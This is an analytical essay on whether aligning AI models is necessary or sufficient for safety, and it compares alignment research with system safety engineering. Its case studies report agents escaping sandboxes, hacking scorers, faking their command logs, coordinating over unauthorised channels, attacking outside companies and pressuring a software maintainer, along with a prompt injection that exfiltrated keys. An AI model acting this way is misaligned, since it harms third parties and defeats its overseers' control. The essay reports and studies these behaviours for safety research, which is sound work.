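# AI alignment as a necessary but insufficient part of sociotechnical safety

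## The dispute, and the reply that both kinds of work are needed

AI alignment research tries to make AI models pursue the goals people intend. System safety, an older branch of engineering, tries to find and control the ways in which a whole system, such as a chemical plant together with its operators, managers and regulators, can hurt someone. Many system safety engineers hold that alignment researchers look for safety inside the model, where it can't be found. A common reply is that an aligned model is not enough, but that no safety programme can succeed if the model pursues goals nobody wanted, so both kinds of work are needed.

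The distinction between a model and a system matters in this dispute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines a model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more models plus the rest of the application, such as a user interface or a content filter. System safety engineers also count the people and organisations around the application as parts of the system.

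### What alignment means

Alignment is a property of a model, the degree to which it pursues the goals its developers or users intend. A misaligned model competently pursues a goal nobody intended, which is different from making mistakes. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a program until it passes its tests. A model that wrote a faulty repair would be making a mistake, but one that rewrote the tests so that the broken program passed would be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

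Somebody also has to fix the target before the results are known. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that because nobody can observe intentions directly and anyone can reconstruct them afterwards, a critic could call almost any harm "unintended", and misalignment would become an explanation for everything. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have done what people wanted. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging only by consequences would have to call that system misaligned in retrospect. Fixing the target in advance avoids this. It also means that an aligned model can do harm and a misaligned one may happen to do none, which is the point the whole dispute depends on.

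### What system safety means

Aerospace engineers created system safety in the 1950s for the ballistic missiles the United States was building, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, said in an interview published by MIT News. The standard safety techniques had missed problems at the interfaces between components until it was too late. Leveson (2011) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that investigators traced a large percentage of the early accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management.

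Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Reliability is how consistently a component meets its specification. Reliable components can still form an unsafe system, though engineers often equate reliability with safety, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and gave off spurious signals, which was expected. The onboard software's programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

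Leveson concludes from cases like this that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and can't be determined by examining any single part. An engineer can work out a valve's reliability by testing it on a bench, but can judge whether it is safe only after learning what plant it will be used in and what the other components do.

The interacting parts include people. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physical cause was a rubber seal, the O-ring, that did not hold back hot gas. But NASA already had data on damage to O-rings from earlier launches, and engineers had voiced worries about how the rings behaved in the cold. The weakness of the backup ring had also been discovered earlier, but, as Leveson recounts, nobody had entered it in the database at the responsible NASA centre, and the people who decided to launch did not know of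 it. A better seal would have prevented the accident, and so would a better database or a launch meeting at which people took the engineers' worries seriously. A "sociotechnical system" is technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it acts.

### From valves to language models

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applied this thinking to AI and concluded that alignment is a system requirement, not a safety measure. A system requirement describes what the builders want the system to do, while safety engineers ask what harm could follow even if the system does exactly that. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car is required to get into the right lane for a coming turn. A matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make anyone else travelling at legal speed brake, accelerate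 or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement on every trip while repeatedly violating the second.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made a related argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, with phishing as their main example. A fraudster asks a language model for an email that mentions an urgent deadline and tells an employee to open an attachment. Office workers routinely send such emails. The harmful part is the attachment, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

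Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model could be guaranteed never to help one only if it refused all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, where its output does damage. For phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists of malicious web addresses. They also think abusers are far easier to catch after the fact, because an analyst can study hundreds of queries from one account, while the model has to decide about each query as it arrives.

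The argument is narrower than the essay's title. Narayanan and Kapoor confine it mainly to misuse and expect it to apply less strongly to accidents, or to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. Even within misuse, they allow a few exceptions for content that is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they say it is important to train models to refuse such requests. The model in the phishing example is aligned by the definition above, since it did what its user intended. The example is therefore good evidence that an aligned model can do harm, but it has no bearing on what happens when a model pursues a goal that no user or developer gave it.

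One of the premises has also weakened since 2024. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by browsing the web, creating files and taking other actions with little or no supervision. They have access to more of the context than a model that only receives a typed question, and Casper and Mindermann report that their use increased sharply during 2025. An agent that builds the fake login page as well as the email has enough information to recognise the fraud. A careful criminal can still split the job between separate conversations, so the argument probably holds, but it now applies best to people who do this.

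Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gets important things right but that its general rule is wrong. Some safety interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it, and it takes skill to tell which is which. This seems right, though it answers a slightly different question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one normally can't judge a model safe without knowing its context, while O'Keefe is discussing where to intervene. Someone can accept their claim and still work on the model, just as a plant engineer can accept what Leveson says about valves and still replace one.

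More recent statements of the system view are, if anything, firmer. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (March 2026), the software engineer Jeffrey Snover argued that only systems, not their components, can be safe or unsafe. He compared asking whether a model is safe to asking whether a hard disk is safe, which depends on whether the disk holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records or is one of many in three data centres that all keep copies. His other example is an app that can only label a picture "hot dog" or "not hot dog", however clever the model inside it is and whatever it may be "thinking". Using the same model to recommend diagnoses in a rural emergency room, with no doctor checking them, would be far more dangerous.

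Snover calls the debate about models a distraction because it takes time away from designing constraints. The examples don't support a claim that strong. The first step in Snover's own method is to understand the component's flaws, and Snover says the most important unsolved problem in the area is turning vague concerns about models into measurements, which requires studying models.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from the history of disasters. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance.) They count procurement, incentives and review procedures as parts of an AI system, alongside the model and its data. In their view, test scores for alignment, fairness or robustness describe a component of that system. Good scores are necessary for responsible design, but they do not show that the whole system is safe.

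### The reply as three claims

That position is already close to the conciliatory reply. The reply is easier to examine as three claims, because a person can accept one and doubt the others:

1. Alignment is necessary. No safety programme can succeed if the model itself pursues unintended goals.
2. Alignment is insufficient. A model can pursue exactly the goals people intended, and serious harm can still follow.
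3. Therefore alignment research and system safety work are complements, which is to say that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

If an airline lets nobody board an international flight without a passport, a passport is necessary for boarding. It is not sufficient, because a traveller also needs a ticket. One traveller who boarded without a passport would refute the claim that it is necessary, and one who had a passport but could not board would refute a claim that it is sufficient.

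The phishing email shows that alignment is not sufficient for safety, because the model did what its user intended and harm followed. The hot dog app seems to be safe without alignment, since it stays harmless whatever its model's goals are. The claim that alignment is necessary therefore cannot hold for every AI system. Its defenders have to limit it to models with enough ability and freedom of action to do damage, and perhaps to get around the controls that people place on them. An ordinary component such as a valve does not get around controls, so the comparison between models and components may fail here.

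Calling the two kinds of work "complements" also adds a claim. Two things are complements when having one makes the other more valuable, as a passport does for a ticket to Tokyo. A passport and an identity card that the same border guard would accept are substitutes, because having one makes the other less valuable. Alignment and the controls around a model both come in degrees. Even if neither is enough alone, it does not follow that improving one always makes improving the other more valuable. The reply needs a separate argument for that, since very good controls might make the next improvement in alignment less urgent.

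### Agreement in words

People who disagree about much else use some version of this formula. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, calls alignment a "crucial subset" of the larger challenge of being confident that powerful AI will do what people intend. Großmann, who denies in the title of the paper that alignment is solvable, writes that technical alignment should complement, not replace, political and institutional measures. Casper and Mindermann arrange their agenda as defence in depth, meaning several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. They warn that better methods are not enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable for what they do. The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, reminded an audience of colleagues that safety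 is expensive and a common good, so developers lack a proper incentive to invest enough in it.

These writers agree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that aligning models is not useless, while Großmann calls it an important form of risk control. Kroll and colleagues say that good alignment scores are necessary for responsible design, which is not the same as saying that nothing can be safe without them. The writers also don't all mean the same thing by alignment. UK AISI includes avoiding harmful side effects and maintaining human oversight. Its list of research goals, *Our priority research areas*, also covers ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which many engineers would classify as outside controls rather than alignment. Khlaaf would not accept calling alignment a "subset" of safety, because in Khlaaf's account a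 requirement and a safety measure are different kinds of thing.

The dispute matters in practice because where people draw the boundary of a field affects which research gets priority and whose voices count in public discussion, as the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*. Two research directors, each with ten engineers for a year, could accept all three claims and still assign different work. One might have the engineers find out what goals a model has learned, while the other has them build access permissions and a system for reporting incidents. Either director could cite the formula to defend the choice, and neither would have any reason to think the other had broken it.

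A reply resolves a dispute if the people who accept it would then make the same decisions about what evidence to demand before a release, which work to do first, and where the money should go. If they would still decide differently, the reply has shifted the dispute to another question, and the next step is to find the belief their decisions depend on.

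## How a model with unintended goals can defeat the controls around it

The argument that alignment is necessary starts from a difference in how things fail. A pressure valve in a chemical plant can stick on any day, but it is no more likely to stick while the relief valve behind it is away for repair. A second valve helps so much because the two fail independently. If each sticks on one day in a thousand, both will be stuck on about one day in a million.

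A bookkeeper's honest mistakes turn up throughout the accounts, including the parts that auditors check every month, but an embezzler puts false entries where nobody looks. An auditor who reviews 90% of the accounts will therefore see about 90% of the mistakes and perhaps none of the theft.

A capable model with an unintended goal is more like the embezzler, though it need not want to hurt anyone. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) retells a case from Australian news reports in which a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check whether it had the right to cancel other people's reservations. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He had not asked for anyone to be removed and told the agent to reverse the change, but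 it could not. The agent exploited the missing check because it offered a way to reach the goal.

### Why the weakest control matters most

Suppose an action could do damage through a hundred routes. Ninety-nine have a control that fails once in 10,000 attempts, and one has no control. A fault that hits a route at random does damage about 1% of the time, but an agent that keeps trying routes until one works does damage every time. Making the ninety-nine controls ten times more reliable would hardly change either figure.

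Now suppose the open route has the same kind of control. The random fault then does damage only 0.01% of the time. An agent that tries every route once still has about a 1% chance of getting through. If it tries every route a hundred times, and each attempt is independent, its chance rises to about 63%, so controls that work very well against accidents can still fail against a persistent agent.

The controls around a model will have gaps, because people design and maintain them and nobody foresees every way around them. When a control blocks a model's unintended goal, as will sometimes happen, the model has a reason to look for a gap. If it is capable enough, it will find one and use it, possibly before anyone notices. Whether harm follows then depends on the model's goal. Alignment is therefore necessary, because a safety programme that ignores the goal relies on the model not becoming too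 good at finding gaps, even though its developers are working to make it more capable.

A critic can object to several steps in this argument. Many unintended goals never run into a control. A model that has learned to flatter its users, for example, can do so without access to other systems. A weak model may never find a gap in the controls. The claim that there will always be gaps is the boldest step, because it has to hold for every set of controls that people could build, not just the existing ones.

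Even someone who doubts that step has a reason to change how they analyse hazards. For a faulty part, an engineer estimates how likely each failure is and what would follow. An opponent who is blocked on one route tries another, so the likelihoods depend on the defences, and the analyst has to ask what the model would try next. Computer security engineers have worked this way for decades. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies their approach to AI agents and treats the model as a potential attacker of the mechanisms that confine it.

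### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The main test of the argument so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the public internet and OpenAI's internal systems, and had to retrieve a secret code, or flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a target program. But agents reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

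OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms of their visit. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, and it could redact non-public information. Most of the roughly 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

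OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Roughly 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

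The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model. These are 22% of the tasks but made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without doing the tasks. However, they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to review their work and reject flags obtained this way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, although many also hoped to find solutions, the motive OpenAI's report stresses. The scorer they expected did not exist, as OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct.

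This was misalignment in the sense defined earlier. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness, so the target was fixed in advance, as Großmann says it must be. The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and a few others that held back from particular steps, but such reservations rarely changed what the agents did. None of them alerted a human, and a scan of all the records found only between three and six that considered it.

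The incident is also consistent with a search that moves to wherever the controls are weak. OpenAI had found an earlier breach at the start of July and closed it, wiping the agents' messages in the process. It restarted the tests on July 7. By the end of the next day, agents had found a new way to write to each other and a new way onto the internet. The longer an agent could work on its task, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

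The agents also had an advantage in numbers. If each agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a gap, 1,200 agents working separately have about a 70% chance that at least one will succeed. Unlike a faulty mechanical part, an agent that succeeds may be able to tell the others, and then all of them can use the gap. In METR's data, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face before one of them confirmed a way to read files there. That share then rose quickly to more than 90%.

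### Failures of the model and failures of the system

Of the kinds of failure behind this incident and several others, Lu and Bengio attribute two mainly to the model, five to the system around it and three to both. The failures below bear most directly on the OpenAI case.

| Where Lu and Bengio place it | Failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reward hacking | Agents calculated flags without doing the tasks, then attacked another company to make the answers look legitimate |
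| Model | Deception | Agents developed ways to make their records show a command other than the one they had run |
| Both | Uncontrolled coordination | Agents shared discoveries and divided up work through a channel that nobody had authorised |
| Both | Failure to stop or ask a human | Agents carried on, and staff who saw some of the activity in May did not grasp what it meant |
| System | Isolation | The sandbox did not keep agents off the internet |
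| System | Too much access | Agents could use a shared service for purposes that OpenAI had not intended |
| System | Weak enforcement of permissions | Agents obtained more authority than OpenAI had given them |
| System | Inadequate monitoring | Tests continued until an alert on July 19 led to a wider investigation |

Having more rows than the model does not make the system more to blame. Lu and Bengio caution that each label gives a failure's primary location, not its only cause. Fixing either the system or the model would probably have prevented the break-in. A secure sandbox would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to do. Even with gaps in the sandbox, Hugging Face would have been unharmed if the agents had stopped when they recognised that the attack was out of scope.

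The two columns of blame are also harder to separate than the table makes them look, because failures in the system helped to produce the failures in the model. Training in badly secured environments had taught the model to look for bad security. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that models had earned rewards for cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often. Some of the training also took place while an earlier version of the message board was in use.

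People missed warnings as well. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages. This resembles the *Challenger* case, where the information existed but had not reached the people who decided to launch. System safety engineers would have expected this kind of failure whatever the agents' goals were.

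### Strong models or weak controls

On one reading, the models' goals led them to defeat the controls. OpenAI had built an isolated environment, had already repaired it once, and employed people to watch it. The agents still got out, in pursuit of a test score. This reading fits OpenAI's warning to security teams that groups of agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment.

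*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers the other reading, in answer to the objection that outside controls cannot contain capable models. The paper traces the escape to three well-known principles that the environment did not fully put into practice:

- Least privilege: each component gets only the permissions that its task needs.
- Complete mediation: something checks every request that crosses the boundary, including indirect ones.
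- Secure information flow: information moves only between parts that have permission to exchange it.

On this account the incident shows that OpenAI built the containment badly, and it does not establish that containment is "inherently ineffective".

The second reading is right about the logic. A burglary through an unlocked window is no evidence that locks don't work. Similarly, the incident doesn't show that alignment is necessary. Showing that would take a case in which a model with unintended goals got past controls that were as good as people can make them.

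But the second reading is a little too easy to defend. Complete mediation means that every request is checked, so any escape through the boundary counts as a failure of complete mediation or of the policy behind it. Someone can always say afterwards that the principles were sound and the implementation was poor. Großmann objects to similar hindsight in talk of "unintended" harm. In a fairer test, engineers would declare beforehand that an environment meets the principles, then give capable models weeks to try to escape and a strong reason to do so.

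The paper accepts that such environments are difficult to build and validate, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. OpenAI adds that production environments change rapidly and that human error often opens gaps. So the two readings differ less about what happened than about whether an organisation can build a sound environment and keep it sound while also doing research. The July incident is some evidence for pessimism, since a leading laboratory failed twice within a few weeks, but it reflects only one laboratory's habits at one time.

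OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not investigate this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments afterwards, the standard instructions and surrounding software of its coding product could cut the rate at which models compromised infrastructure by more than 99%.

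Because several layers were missing, the experiments do not show that the agents would have defeated a full set of controls. They also do not show that outside controls would have been enough. An instruction to stay within bounds only works on a model that follows it, so at least part of that hundredfold drop may reflect how the model responds to instructions rather than how well anything confines it. The result also suggests that a misaligned model may not have one fixed goal in every setting, since changing its instructions and surrounding software may be enough to change what it pursues.

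### What the model contributes when a barrier is weak

A better way to isolate the model's contribution is to leave the barrier weak and change the model. Something close to this happened by accident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Lu and Bengio point out that an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one reached the same conclusion and stopped. The barrier had failed in both cases, so the different outcomes came from the models' behaviour. Two cases are far too few to establish a trend.

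The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's hacking safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one of these runs, Lu and Bengio report, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, invented people to vouch for it, and kept pressing the project's human maintainer to accept it after the harmful code was discovered. In the other 34 runs, the model had the same freedom but did nothing that Anthropic counts as unsanctioned. Open access makes this kind of harm possible, but whether it happens also depends on how the model behaves.

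Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 along with tests of how often the model reaches outside its sandbox. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, without some of the safeguards against misuse. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the new model was less inclined to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. According to figures published that month by the news site Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

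This is the best evidence here that work on the model improves safety when a barrier is weak. The improvement was large and did not require a stronger sandbox. But 3.1% is still a significant rate when many agents run at once. At that rate, about 37 of 1,200 agents would go out of bounds, and the July incident shows what can follow when a single agent passes on what it has found. The test also does not show what would happen with a strong barrier, where the difference between the two models might matter much less.

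A further problem is that the newer model often suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from the newer model being better at recognising tests rather than at staying within bounds.

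This can't safely be credited with the whole improvement, because Mythos 5, the older model, often suspected tests too. It still went out of bounds in 39% of scenarios. In its system card for Mythos 5, a report on testing published in June 2026, Anthropic called the rate of such awareness significant and noted that the model did not always put it into words. In the same card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 better aligned than other developers' models and almost all earlier Claude models, but acknowledged that it sometimes took reckless actions for a user's goals. By September, after the incidents in security tests had come to light, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

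A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use, depending on what it thinks the test rewards. The agents in OpenAI's tests knew that something was scoring them, and they behaved worse because they put their effort into fooling the scorer. Mythos 5.2 may well have recognised that it was being tested when the 3.1% rate was measured, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

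## Whether safety can be had without an aligned model

Alignment is not necessary for safety if there is even one safe way to run a capable model with unintended goals. Several engineers and computer scientists think they know of one. Some would design the surrounding system to tolerate a bad component. Others would confine the model so tightly that its goals hardly matter, or rely on well-behaved AI systems to overpower the rest. People can also decline to build or use the model.

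### Unreliable parts in safe systems

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, follows Leveson in arguing that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A reliable tool can still serve a bad purpose. For example, a government that wants to persecute a minority can do more harm with accurate facial recognition than with an error-prone version. High reliability isn't necessary because other parts of a system can make up for a component's errors. AI weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews update them with real-time measurements and pilots are trained to respond to sudden changes, so a wrong forecast may cost an airline money without endangering anyone.

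Leveson gives more examples of safe but unreliable parts. Some machines fail into a safe state. Human operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that turned out to be dangerous, which is unreliable behavior by the engineer's definition. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. The navy can safely give that power to so many people because a sailor who uses it by mistake only makes the pilot fly another circuit, and no sailor of that rank can order a plane to land.

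These examples bear on alignment only if alignment is a kind of reliability. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak comes close to this view in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which describes alignment as reasonable compliance with a written specification, to as many "nines" as the stakes require (99.999% has five). In an online discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that compliance takes more than ability. Some people commit armed robbery, and it would be odd to say that they lacked the capability to follow the law.

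Leveson's own account favours the objection. Leveson lists three ways in which highly reliable software can still be unsafe:

- The behaviour that the requirements call for is itself dangerous.
- The requirements leave out something that safety depends on.
- The software does unintended things that go beyond its requirements.

A model that rewrites a program's tests so that the program passes them fits the last description, or the second if nobody told it to leave the tests alone. So misalignment is one of the dangers that reliability does not remove. Evidence that a system can be safe with unreliable parts does not show that it can be safe with misaligned ones.

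The weather forecasts are also harmless because the model can only put numbers on a screen and the pilot has other instruments. If the model had acquired a goal of its own and skewed its forecasts to serve that goal, the pilot's radar would still give the passengers a good deal of protection. The example therefore supports narrow outputs and independent checks more than it supports ignoring a model's goals.

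### Treating the model as untrusted

Security researchers have worked out this kind of confinement in detail. An operating system lets people run programs they don't trust, because it checks each attempt to open a file or use the network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that developers treat the model inside an agent the same way and assume nothing about its goals. They then have to trust the operating system, the sandbox, the rules, and a "reference monitor" that allows or refuses each action. These are part of what security engineers call the trusted computing base, which they try to keep small because a flaw anywhere in it can undo the protection.

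A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, illustrates why least privilege matters. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address would send the keys to the attacker. An agent with access only to the commands its task required could not have leaked the keys this way.

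In the OpenAI incident, complete mediation failed because a service that fetched software packages could also make other internet requests for the agents.

These protections work the same way whether an attacker has tricked the model, the model has made a mistake, or it is pursuing its own goal. They are also easy to strengthen because, if enforcement works, removing a permission never reopens an action that the rules already forbid. Retraining offers no such guarantee, since fixing one behaviour can alter another.

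In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the alignment of opaque models intractable and urge engineers to stop trying. Their survey of systems suggests that safety without alignment gets harder to achieve as AI does more of the work. In a self-driving car that uses AI mainly to perceive the road, conventional software that engineers fully understand can often guard the rest. For a general-purpose agent that writes programs and handles correspondence, it is hard even to specify a correct result, and checking one is likely to require more AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, and call for research on how to build them. They still describe internal tuning that reduces a model's false outputs as "welcome and necessary".

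The hardest part of confinement is writing the rules. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives an open-ended request in ordinary language, and the permissions it needs change as it works. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in each case, which formal policy languages cannot express. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, existing tools that translate such requests into formal rules typically rely on a language model whose output nobody validates. That model becomes part of the trusted computing base, so its alignment matters.

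Even when rules are perfectly enforced, an agent can do harm without breaking them. An agent that maintains a hospital's software needs permission to change it. A reference monitor can confirm that the agent edited only permitted files and still allow an edit that sabotages the dosing of a drug. This case fits the limits the security researchers set on their proposal, which does not address how to remove deception from models or broader questions of existential risk.

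In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose avoiding much of this difficulty by confining experimental agents to a sandbox where the only tool is a theorem prover. In the long run, they would base safety on an agent's rationality, drawing on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves unless they respect other people's freedom and well-being. Other researchers have checked a formal version of Gewirth's argument by computer.

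But an agent can accept a valid proof and not act on it. Kornai and colleagues put this first in their list of hard problems, with the example of a person who knows they shouldn't eat the cheesecake but eats it anyway. If developers did get an agent to live by Gewirth's principle, they would have aligned it by a different method, because it would have the goal they intended.

### Overpowering an unaligned model

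Barak also claims in the essay that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He starts with the example of North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and a leader he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. With those weapons, it might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger.

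Barak infers that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. If computing resources roughly determine power, people can stay safe by devoting far more of them to defence than attackers have. Barak also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its size. For example, killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in a series of small ones.

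Readers disputed this in the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. One expected superintelligent systems to squeeze a century of technological progress into about five years, producing many lethal technologies, each of which defenders would need to answer. If they had an independent 90% chance of surviving each of ten such technologies, they would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. Another reader pointed out that the most powerful system could copy itself widely, and that if people fail to align AI, different systems may go wrong for the same reason. There might then be few aligned systems to defend anyone.

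Barak guessed that 5,000 biologists working on defence would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible. A commenter doubted this would hold for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and guessed that the attackers' advantage could be well over 100 to one.

Barak concedes that unaligned systems would have to be "completely dominated" by aligned ones, in the way that the United States dominates North Korea but not Russia. The argument therefore still requires most powerful models to be aligned, though not all of them, and it doesn't help developers who have failed to align any. One commenter accepted Barak's condition but doubted that the world would meet it, because a few projects may hold most of the power and misaligned systems are easier to build. Barak answered that customers will pay for alignment because it makes AI useful.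 The commenter replied that a model pretending to be aligned would seem just as useful until it was too late.

### Declining to build or use it

Leveson remarks that the surest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion is not to build the bomb. Dobbe gives similar advice about general-purpose AI, based on what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility": software lacks the physical limits that steel and concrete put on a machine's complexity, so people can easily write programs that nobody understands well enough to predict. Dobbe sees large generative models as the extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe concludes that for many safety-critical uses, it makes more sense to build simpler models or find other solutions.

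Leveson has argued against a broader conclusion of this kind. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other quickly and unexpectedly, and that people should not build such systems when an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, found this too pessimistic, because Perrow considered only backups as a remedy. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system and loosen the links between its parts. They can prepare for accidents without predicting every cause, as when they equip a ship with lifeboats. This is a good answer to Perrow, but it is weaker against Dobbe because nobody knows how to simplify a large language model the way an engineer simplifies a chemical plant, and Dobbe already recommends replacing it with a smaller, specialised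 model.

A bigger difficulty is that declining to use an AI system protects people only from that system. A hospital that refuses to use a general-purpose model for diagnosis will avoid its misdiagnoses, but other people's agents can still attack the hospital, as happened to Hugging Face. Declining would remove that danger only if everyone did it.

In a reply to Stephen Casper's essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that to avoid extinction, either nobody must ever build superintelligence, or people must both work out adequate practices for building it and follow them. Byrnes thinks all of these are very hard, and doubts that a permanent ban would hold because "forever is a very long time". Even if he is right, a ban is a safety programme that could succeed without anyone aligning a model, so alignment can be necessary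 only for those who build superintelligence.

### Which versions of "necessary" survive

As a claim about every AI product, necessity fails, as the hot dog app and the weather forecasts illustrate.

Whether autonomous agents with wide access can be safe without being aligned depends on whether they need that access. An agent that summarises documents can usually do without the internet, and without it the agent's goals matter much less. An agent that runs a company's servers has to be able to shut them down. Its owner could require a person to approve every irreversible step, but would lose much of the speed that made the agent attractive. Alignment is necessary for such agents when the job requires enough power to do serious harm and nobody can check each use of that power in time.

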